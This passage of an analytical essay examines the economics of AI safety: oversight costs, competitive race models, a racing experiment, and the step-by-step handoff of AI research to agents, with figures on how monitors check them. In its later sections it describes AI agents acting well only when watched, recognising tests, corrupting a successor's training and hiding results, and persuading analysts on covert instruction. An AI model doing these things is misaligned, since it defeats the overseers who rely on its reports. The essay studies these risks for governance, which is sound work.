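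More reliable agents also need fewer checks. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error. For an 80 per cent chance that each stretch of work is free of errors, a person has to check about every 22 steps. At 99.9 per cent reliability, a check about every 223 steps is enough. So if an agent became ten times as fast but made a tenth as many errors per step, the rival in the review example could have no greater advantage than before. But this calculation assumes that errors are independent accidents. An AGI with an unwanted aim might behave perfectly for thousands of steps because it expected someone to be checking, so its record would be a poor guide to how much oversight it needed.

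Where people still check an AI's work, researchers can make each check easier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on overreliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong answer. People engaged more with the task when checking took less effort or when they could see that a mistake would have serious consequences. Designers can also save people's attention for the decisions that need it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends that an agent do routine work on its own within declared limits and pause before irreversible or high-stakes actions.

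AI reviewers can also shorten the wait for review. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports median waits of one to five minutes for a first AI review, while Monperrus says human feedback routinely takes more than a day. The two figures come from different projects, and a quick review may be shallow.

### Methods that survive mistakes and inspections

A cheap method is of little use if its users can easily set it up wrongly or, like the operators at Chernobyl, don't understand its purpose. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a smaller failure of this kind, in an experiment where a prompt gave reviewers a figure for how often the writer of a draft made mistakes. When the prompt gave the true rate, 30 per cent, reviewers looked up at least one source in all 40 reviews. When it gave 3 per cent, they looked up nothing in 29 out of 40. Reviewers who looked up a line exposing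 the wrong figure always corrected it, so the method worked when they used it. A tool that measured the error rate itself and set the amount of checking to match would be harder to misuse by accident.

Outsiders also need to be able to tell whether a developer is using a method. An inspector could test whether an AGI has access to the internet, but would find it much harder to tell whether a manager had read a plan before approving it, because a log of approvals would show only that somebody had clicked to approve. Byrnes added a point about outside checks to his 2021 post after Koen Holtman raised it in the comments.

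Holtman also disputed that a lower tax is always better. He argued that people working on governance want dials that a law or social contract can force selfish developers to use. Being able to detect a developer who sets the dial wrongly matters more to them than the cost to that developer. He also disliked the word "tax", because people in American and British politics often use it for things they want the government to stop doing. Byrnes replied that far more people will comply with a tax of 0.1 per cent than with one of 80 per cent, even if the authorities enforce both. He doubted that enforcement could be perfect, since somebody could do AGI research in a hidden basement or a secret military base. They largely agreed in the end that cost and enforceability are separate properties and that both matter.

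For a developer who cares only about money, cheaper safety measures and stronger enforcement can substitute for each other. Suppose a safety measure costs $16 million, and a developer who skips it has a 20 per cent chance of paying a $50 million fine. The expected fine is $10 million, so the developer skips the measure. Researchers could change that decision by halving the measure's cost to $8 million, or inspectors could do so by doubling the chance of detection, which would raise the expected fine to $20 million. But if dropping human review becomes more profitable each year, as in the review example, a fine large enough today may soon be too small. Holtman's priority therefore requires either penalties that grow with the profits from cheating or research that keeps the cost down.

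### Doesn't safety pay for itself?

Customers want reliable systems and will often pay for them, so safety is not the pure loss that talk of a tax can suggest. In *Counting the Bandages*, for example, reviewers who trusted the writer too much saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but they let through more errors, which added 135 minutes per draft later at the prompt's figure of 600 minutes per error. Skipping the checks would have saved time overall only if each error added less than about 95 minutes. These times were stated in a prompt rather than measured, but any company that has to repair its own mistakes faces a similar calculation.

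The calculation changes if others bear the loss. If the company that skipped the checks bore only 60 of those 600 minutes, it would spend 13.5 minutes per draft on repairs and still save 21. In an AGI catastrophe, almost all the harm would fall on people other than the developer. Insurance could in principle make the developer pay in advance, but Byrnes doubts that it would work for accidents so strange that nobody can price them, or so bad that nobody is left to sue.

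Experience is also a poor guide to rare disasters. *Counting the Bandages* suggests a rule for deciding when it is safe to stop reviewing a kind of task. If the highest acceptable error rate is *q*, a company should first see about 3/*q* audits in a row without an error. That is a manageable 300 audits for an error rate of 1 per cent, but 3 million for a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. In the meantime, customers couldn't tell if the true risk were ten times higher. They may well reward a developer for fixing everyday faults and then, once those are rare, prefer a rival whose system doesn't wait for a human.

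### What developers choose to pay for

A developer's reasons for investing in safety partly determine whether it will use a less costly method. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer who is reasonable but rushed, perhaps because a less responsible competitor is a year behind. This developer shares the safety researchers' concerns and chooses the measures that reduce risk most for a given cost. Another developer cares less about the risk but will make concessions up to some limit, for example to keep valuable employees who threaten to quit. If those employees choose the concessions well, the result is much the same. In both cases, researchers who halve the cost of a good method can expect the developer to get more safety from the same budget.

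A developer trying to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff may instead pay for what those people ask for, even if it does little to reduce the risk. A cheap and effective method can go unused because nobody outside the company has heard of it. Researchers who want such a developer to keep human oversight have to lower its cost and also make the case for it to the people pressuring the developer.

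## When does competition push safety below what every competitor wants?

How much human oversight a developer keeps depends partly on how much it expects its rivals to keep. The following invented game shows how this can leave all of them with less oversight than any of them wanted.

Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. Each chooses either careful oversight or thin oversight, which is faster but riskier. If they make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A developer with thin oversight beats a careful one 80 per cent of the time. But if the winner has thin oversight, its system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys the prize. The table gives a developer's average winnings.

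| | Rival is careful | Rival is thin |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 50 | 20 |
| Developer is thin | 64 | 40 |

The 64, for example, is an 80 per cent chance of winning times an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophe, times 100. A developer scores higher with thin oversight whatever its rival does, so both choose it and average 40, although both would prefer the 50 they would average if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help much, because a developer that believes its rival's promise to be careful still scores higher with thin oversight.

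### When both developers fear a catastrophe

In the game so far, a developer that causes a catastrophe loses only the prize. Suppose that in a catastrophe each developer also loses an amount, L, whichever of them caused it. Against a careful rival, going thin adds 14 to a developer's average winnings but creates a 16 per cent chance of losing L, so care is better if L is above 87.5. Against a thin rival, going thin adds 20 and raises the chance of a catastrophe only from 16 to 20 per cent, because the rival would probably have won anyway. Care is better in this case only if L is above 500.

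So if L is below 87.5, both developers go thin, and if it is above 500, both are careful. In between, each does best by copying the other, so two careful developers will stay careful. Two thin ones will also stay thin, even though both would be better off if they switched to being careful together. Carlsmith's two countries are in a similar position, because rushing looks responsible to each only because its rival is sure to rush.

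The outcome in this middle range depends on whether the developers trust each other to be careful. With L at 200, two careful developers average 50 each and two thin ones average zero, but a developer should choose care only if it thinks its rival is at least 40 per cent likely to do the same. That threshold is 89 per cent with L at 100 and about 7 per cent with L at 400. Promises help more here than in the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that believes its rival will be careful has no reason to go thin.

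### Can liability and customers reward care?

Liability law could impose an extra cost on only the developer whose system causes a catastrophe, instead of leaving both developers to suffer equally. Care would still become the better reply to a careful rival when that cost passes 87.5, but the threshold against a thin rival would fall from 500 to 200. It would fall because a developer facing a thin rival can do little about the shared danger, but can remove its own risk of having to pay by being careful.

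Tan's *The Suicide Region* develops this point for states. Standard investment theory predicts that investors will wait when uncertainty is extreme, yet Tan observes that the United States and China are accelerating AI investment while acknowledging the danger of a catastrophe. In Tan's model, a disaster that would ruin both sides equally does not affect either side's decision about when to move. Waiting becomes worthwhile only if each side's private liability is large enough, and it is hard to see who would collect damages from either state.

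Liability has a limit for companies too, because raising a penalty beyond what a developer owns would make no difference to its choice. A cost of 200 is twice the prize in the game, and a developer with no other large assets couldn't pay that much.

Customers could also help protect safety by preferring the careful developer's product. The game gives a thin developer an 80 per cent chance of beating a careful one, on the assumption that customers value speed more than care. If their demand for reliability reduced that chance to below 60 per cent, each developer would do better by being careful whatever its rival did, so neither would have to trust the other. A developer's reputation with regulators, investors and possible recruits could have the same effect.

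This is a good reason to doubt that competition always makes products less safe. But customers can't judge the risk of a rare disaster from a developer's everyday record, as the previous section showed.

### Release now or keep testing?

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents an economic model in which two firms each have an AI system that might be unsafe. Each firm can release its system immediately or test it privately before deciding. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe. The firm that releases first wins a larger share of the market, and a firm pays for only part of any harm its system causes.

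With a single firm, a regulator could correct the timing through liability alone. The share of the harm that the firm pays for has to equal its share of the total benefit, which is its profit plus the benefit to customers. If customers gain three dollars for every dollar of profit, for example, the firm should pay for a quarter of the harm. It then weighs the risks and benefits in the same proportion as society does.

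With two firms, this liability rule may not be enough. Each can still release too early for fear of losing the larger market share, even when both would earn more by waiting. Choi and colleagues find that this is more likely when the two systems are built alike. If one is safe, the other probably is too, so there will be a valuable market to divide and more reason to release first. In some cases, it is stable for both firms to wait and also stable for both to release early, and a firm releases early only because it fears missing out.

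Competition can also delay releases. If private tests reveal little and the two systems are very similar, each firm may hold back and let the other find out whether the technology is safe. As the probability of an unsafe system rises, the firms in the model go from releasing too early to releasing later than would maximize their joint profit. At still higher probabilities, neither firm releases at first, whether they compete or cooperate, so a sufficiently obvious danger can stop the race. But the model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and prevent any further harm, which would not be possible with an AGI that had escaped its developer's control.

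### How much safety do racing teams give up?

Developers can usually cut safety a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race of this kind. Each of *n* teams has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI and ends the race. That AI is a success with probability equal to the team's *s*, and a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

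A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *se*ε/μ. The expected loss from the added risk of disaster is ε/*n*, because the team has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Teams settle where the gain and loss are equal, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. Teams are safer when capability differs widely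 among them, because skipping precautions then makes less difference to who wins. They are less safe when there are more of them or when they dislike each other more.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The following chances of disaster come from their formulas with μ = 2, so giving up all precautions helps a team as much as a gain in capability equal to half the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

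| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak can hope to win only by taking risks, and a strong team that learns a rival is close behind has to take risks to stay in front. When enmity and μ are both low, though, it is safer for every team to know all the capabilities than for each to know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now compare their systems on public tests, so the case with no information is probably the least realistic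 one.

With full knowledge, a lead also allows the strongest team to be safer. Suppose it leads the next team by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. To overtake it, the second team would have to be less safe by Δ, for a payoff of at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is its enmity. These payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can be that safe without tempting the second team to overtake. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead reduces the risk to 40 per cent, and a lead of 0.5 would allow complete safety.

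This result gives some support to people who want a responsible developer to get far ahead. But large leads are hard to count on. The average gap between the two strongest teams is μ/(*n* + 1). When μ is 2, it shrinks from about 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. And because capability in the model is random, the model leaves out what teams would do to gain a lead. A team that sees a rival pulling ahead might spend more, steal the rival's work or cut its own precautions early.

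Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every version of the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing this by building trust between groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Developers could also adopt a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to share very large gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a promise to their model and works out when firms would rationally join and when joining would guarantee full safety. Firms would still want to keep the promise after learning more about the competition.

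In the two-developer game, sharing the prize can give developers a reason to be careful. Suppose the winner must give the loser a fixed share, and a catastrophe carries no penalty beyond the loss of the prize. If the loser's share is above 32 per cent, a developer does better by being careful when its rival is careful. Above about 45 per cent, it does better by being careful whatever its rival does, because it would rather receive nearly half of a prize that survives than win a larger share of one that might not.

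### Does another competitor make the race more dangerous?

More teams make the race more dangerous in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

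Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds a more general advantage in having more developers. In this model, every developer brings an AI system to market and decides how much it may do without human permission. More freedom makes a system more competitive, but if even one system exceeds an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The danger therefore depends on the system with the most freedom.

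A developer whose AI has less freedom than the most permissive rival's can loosen its restrictions and become more competitive without adding to the danger, so it keeps loosening until it matches that rival. In equilibrium, all the developers give their AIs the same freedom, even if some fear a catastrophe far more than others. The developer that most wants to win has the strongest temptation to go further, so it determines which levels of freedom can last. The others end up with its standard even if none of them values winning as much.

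In Polborn's model, the worst outcome is that no developer restricts its system, and this outcome is always stable. Once everyone else has removed their restrictions, a developer that keeps its own loses customers without preventing a catastrophe. Safer outcomes can also be stable, and Polborn notes that developers who moved one after another could coordinate on the safest of these. But if a small technical advantage is very likely to decide who wins, only the worst outcome is stable, even when each developer values winning far less than it fears a catastrophe.

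More competitors can help in this model because each gains less from being slightly less cautious than the others. A competitor that loosens its restrictions has a good chance of changing who wins if there are two competitors, and a smaller chance if there are ten. Polborn concludes that two is the worst number of competitors if winning is worth little compared with avoiding a catastrophe. The condition Polborn derives for a safer equilibrium implies that the incentive to be reckless is stronger with two competitors than with three if winning is worth less than avoiding a catastrophe, and weaker if winning is worth more. A single developer would be safer than two or three competitors.

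A year later, Polborn and two colleagues used a different model and reached the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms in an industry. Each firm splits its share between speed, which helps it reach AGI first, and safety. When more firms share the pool, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

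The two results are compatible because they concern different decisions. Polborn's earlier model is about how far to loosen restrictions when all the products will compete side by side, while the joint model is about how to spend a limited budget in a race to be first. A government deciding whether to encourage a merger would need to know which decision contributes more to the danger, and neither model shows this. Both imply that competition is more dangerous than having one developer that considers only its own gains and losses.

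Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them race, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that succeeds. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that leaves the race would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

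The two-developer game has a similar case. With L at 450, a developer that wins with thin oversight loses 10 on average, since an 80 per cent chance of the prize is worth 80 and a 20 per cent chance of the catastrophe is an expected loss of 90. If both developers race with thin oversight, each loses 50 on average. But if one dropped out and left a rival with thin oversight to win, it would lose 90 on average. Staying in the race is therefore its best available choice, even though it would much prefer that nobody raced.

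Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may support common rules because the rules reduce the pressure to keep pace with rivals. This could explain how a company can sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on the technology it warns about. But any particular company may be insincere, since it might ask for rules that would burden its competitors more than itself.

Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, a richer firm may spend enough of the money on safety to make a disaster less likely. Restricting every developer's computing power could therefore backfire in a market with two firms and help in one with twenty. In the model, a firm's credible commitment to go slowly also helps, because it gives rivals less reason to hurry.

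### What happens when people play the race?

The models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly, which real people may not do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment that tested how people behave. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

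Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half, and Unsafe also earned more points in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended at random, after about nine on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, which the players shared if they tied.

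A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. An occasional Unsafe choice was still tempting, because one in nine rounds was enough to win the whole prize against a rival who always played Safe. In the 60 per cent group, that one choice carried a setback risk of only about 7 per cent.

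Before they collected any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks to affect their choices. Neither prediction came true. People in the 60 and 90 per cent groups chose Unsafe about equally often. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and its members chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the other results agree on this one.)

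When the researchers looked for other patterns in the data, the clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Suppose a player had a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after a round in which both players chose Safe. If the rival had chosen Unsafe in that round instead, the estimated chance would be about 65 per cent. This is what one would expect if a rival's carelessness gives others a reason to race.

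But the size of this effect is uncertain. Some pairs may play Unsafe more than others throughout, which can look like copying. When Fernández Domingos and Han gave each pair its own baseline, the estimated rise was only from 50 to about 57 per cent, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). They also note that each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the rival's last move.

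The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe next. This result was barely significant when the analysis accounted for players' first-round choices (p = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

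A larger problem for the argument about competition is that the experiment had no group that developed the technology without a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition and how much from the higher pay for Unsafe choices. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody faced the shared danger that is central to most of the models. In the 10 per cent group, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect slightly more points than two who always chose Safe, so the race to the bottom wasn't against their interests.

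Fernández Domingos and Han also compared the results with an evolutionary model, in which players gradually imitate strategies that earn more. Some players always choose Safe and some always choose Unsafe. Others open with one of these and then copy their rival's last move. Two copiers who open with the same move repeat it for the whole race, so a pair that opens with Unsafe stays unsafe even though either player would switch if the other did. Earlier evolutionary models of AI races, including some of Han's own, often left out such copying.

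If players in the model imitate success strongly, the strategy of always choosing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10 per cent. At 60 per cent, copiers who open with Unsafe do best, and at 90 per cent, copiers who open with Safe do. But the model fits the experiment best when imitation is weak and players often choose strategies at random. A player comparing strategies would then switch to one that earned 50 points more only about 62 per cent of the time. The model can reproduce the general pattern but gives little reason to think participants had found the best way to play.

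### Is AI development really a race?

Talk of a race can help create one. In the two-developer game with L at 200, a developer that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to be careful will be careful too. If a speech or newspaper report lowers that estimate to 30 per cent, the developer stops being careful. Its rival notices and does the same, so the report looks accurate even if it was false when it appeared.

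Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry about this dynamic between the United States and China. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has since said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, but warn the United States could provoke it into doing so. Tan observes that both countries are accelerating AI investment, which is consistent with this view because a country can invest heavily in useful AI without trying to be the first to build something smarter than any human.

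The kind of race people think they are in also matters. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an international treaty on safety seemed "fanciful". A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes his remark as an example of the arms-race explanation for continued AI development. In a prisoner's dilemma, such pessimism would be justified unless someone could enforce the treaty or change the payoffs. But if both sides fear a catastrophe enough to prefer being careful whenever the other is, an agreement needs less enforcement, and the main task is to give each side good evidence of what the other is doing.

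Both developers have to fear a catastrophe for this to work. Suppose one developer in the game believes a thin winner would cause a catastrophe only 2 per cent of the time, instead of 20 per cent. By its own estimate, going thin against a careful rival would earn it 78.4 instead of 50 and add only a 1.6 per cent chance of a shared loss. It would choose care only if that loss were greater than 1,775, compared with 87.5 for a developer that believed the 20 per cent figure. If the loss were below 1,775, it would go thin even against a rival it trusted completely.

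## How does human oversight erode step by step?

In the previous section's games, a developer chose its level of oversight in a single move. A real company can lose most of its oversight without making that choice, by delegating one task at a time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes this process at the companies that train the most capable AI models. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. It defines "handoff" as the companies' step-by-step delegation of AI research, including safety and deployment decisions, to their own AI agents. Handoff is complete when agents develop their successors and no person directs, performs, reviews or authorises any of the work.

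### From writing code to approving releases

Agents first write research code, prepare training data and supply the scores from which a new model learns. They soon produce more than people can read, so the company has other agents check the results and watch for harmful behaviour. People keep the decisions longest. They choose which questions to investigate, a task Pistillo and colleagues call direction-setting, and authorise steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run, releasing a model or relaxing the monitoring of agents.

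Companies probably let agents write code before letting them choose research directions because code can be checked sooner. A test can show within minutes whether code runs, but it may take months to learn whether a line of research was worth pursuing, so companies have less evidence that agents are good at choosing one.

People can also lose control of decisions gradually. A research director who once approved every experiment might end up signing a weekly list that an agent has drawn up, though the director's formal authority has not changed.

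### Why the last human tasks are hard to keep

Pistillo and colleagues explain the pressure with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If agents take over a share *p* of a process and do that share *s* times as fast, the whole process runs 1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as fast. A company that keeps a tenth of the work for people can therefore speed up at most tenfold, however fast the agents get.

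Suppose a project has ten steps that each take a person a day, and an agent can do any of them in a tenth of a day. Handing over the first step shortens the project from 10 days to 9.1, so the company can complete about 10 per cent more projects. Handing over the last step shortens it from 1.9 days to 1, and the company can complete 90 per cent more. Each handover saves 0.9 days, but the last one increases output more because the only remaining human step takes up more than half of the project's time.

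The same arithmetic may explain why developers would remove authorisation last. A week spent deciding whether to release a model is about 4 per cent of a six-month development cycle, so few managers would bother to cut it. If agents shrink the rest of the cycle to two weeks, that week becomes a third of the total, and managers have a stronger reason to cut it.

Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its AI model, Claude, spends around 80 per cent of its working sessions waiting for human input. This figure may overstate how much human checking slows the work, since some of the waiting presumably happens while people are asleep or in meetings. It doesn't measure how long they spend checking.

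A human task also slows a project only if the project could otherwise move forward. If an experiment has to wait three days for computers, a person can review the plan during that time without delaying the experiment. Pistillo and colleagues describe computing power as a clear limit on AI progress. Companies may therefore keep human review longer where chips are scarce, as long as they schedule it while experiments wait for computers.

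### How far has delegation gone?

Most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026. By November, Anthropic was reporting more than 90 per cent. These figures are weak evidence of who makes the decisions, because an engineer may have told Claude exactly what to write.

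Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring delegated judgement. It rates research tasks on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led under 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. It at least "collaborated" on more than 90 per cent, where collaborating means doing large parts of a task under close direction.

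Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings. An outsider with the same records might reach a different figure, but the rise is so steep that they would probably still find an increase.

Anthropic also says that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of its research that the company measured. Pistillo and colleagues reply that an average can hide a line of research in which agents already lead every task. They may be right, and figures for each line of research would settle the question. But they overreach in their executive summary when they say the 26 per cent means companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions. The figure counts tasks whose results a person still approves, and they say later in the report that people still control the consequential decisions.

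OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. They say that companies expect to complete Handoff in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI's stated target for March 2028, however, is an automated AI researcher, which could do a researcher's whole job without having the authority to approve its own release.

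METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has made the most extensive independent check. Its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff from August to October 2026. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). They attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. People mostly used AI as an assistant, but METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon" (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

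Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate in informal polls, putting their own speed-up from the latest internal model at around 12 times. METR considered this very weak evidence, since people had answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. In a review that May, METR (2026) had already found that an Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how the company framed its questions.

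METR's findings are also hard to check. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify. If he is right that such details could speed up rivals, competition also gives developers a reason to keep outside overseers less informed.

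### Who checks the agents?

Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action before an agent could take it and blocked about one in 47,000. Since the agents made more than a billion decisions that month, it must have blocked over 21,000. Another system read the agents' transcripts afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week. Further automated checks reduced these to about 50 that a person looked at.

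Pistillo and colleagues calculate from these figures that the platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. On that estimate, a person reviews one transcript in every one to two million. They infer that at OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of the agents' coding sessions went to human review.

These figures cover only dedicated safety review. Engineers also read some of the code that agents write for them. At the 802-developer software company that He and colleagues tracked, people still reviewed most proposed code changes. But an engineer checking whether the code works may miss something that a safety reviewer would notice.

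No company could employ enough people to read a billion decisions a month, so the realistic alternative to an AI monitor is often no check at all. Delegating review to AI can increase oversight if the monitors catch what matters and people can act on it in time. Apollo Research has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in records of real agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people behind those monitors. They also warn that a monitor may share the blind spots of the agents it watches.

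A warning is useful only if somebody responds quickly. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags needing human attention. At Anthropic's usual 50 a week, reviewers would need nearly two years to clear them. Pistillo and colleagues admit reviewers could work faster in an emergency, but they don't know whether that would be fast enough.

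### When an agent trains its successor

Pistillo and colleagues mainly worry that a company will unknowingly hand its research to a misaligned agent, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Tests may not reveal such an agent, because models increasingly recognise tests and can change their behaviour during them. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that Anthropic's researchers had trained to be misaligned.

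An agent that works on training could corrupt the data or scores its successor learns from. If it also works on evaluations, it could hide the result. The company would then give the successor the same job, and the successor would be better at it. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". Letting agents make decisions would make the cycle worse, since an agent that sets priorities could favour kinds of model that are harder to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste time. The argument requires only that agents can influence the next model while people are losing the ability to notice, not that AI progress becomes explosively fast.

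One reason for doubt is that a misaligned agent may not know how to pass its aims on to its successor if nobody knows how to make a model pursue a chosen aim reliably. But it could still do damage by making its successor less trustworthy and hiding this, which is probably much easier than passing on its aims accurately.

Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did, so a test of one agent may be a poor guide to how thousands behave together. The company also built agents to research how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and reports that they outperformed human researchers. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Delegating some research to AI systems could therefore help people keep control of them, if people can check the results.

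### Who can still object?

A person who is formally part of a decision may have no real influence over it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that the person needs enough time, information, incentive and mental engagement to contest what a machine proposes. Suppose an executive has until the evening to decide whether to approve a training run. If she has only an AI agent's summary, she may not learn about a failed test that it omits. Even with the full results, she might not know how to interpret them. And if a delay would damage her career while a bad approval would probably go unnoticed, she has little reason to look for problems.

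Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, even when other evidence shows that the advice is wrong. In October 2026, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin at Anthropic published an experiment on a closely related question, how far an AI agent can sway experts who think they are deciding for themselves. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts used Claude to evaluate an advice programme for fictional farms. Each analyst made four choices between two reasonable methods, such as two ways to measure productivity. The researchers had secretly told each agent to argue for a randomly picked option in each choice, without distorting the data.

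The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. Those who had already stated a preference changed their minds in 60 per cent of cases if the agent disagreed with them and in 6 per cent if it agreed. Afterwards, 77 per cent used the agent's arguments to explain at least one of their choices, but only 15 per cent said where the arguments came from.

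Because both options were defensible, an analyst who followed a good argument wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The experiment covered a single task, and the agents were instructed to push, according to UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases*. The effect on the final recommendation was also weaker. When the agent's preferred method favoured expanding the programme, 54 per cent of the analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 per cent otherwise, a difference that wasn't statistically significant in the researchers' main analysis (p = 0.069), according to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*. Still, a coin toss determined most of the methods in these studies, and 52 per cent of the analysts who answered a final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

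The agents may have helped as well. Analysts who used one took a median of 65 minutes, and 3 out of 50 made serious errors of method. Another 11 analysts who chose to work without AI took 90 minutes, and 6 made such errors. But this second group had less experience on average, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to AI.

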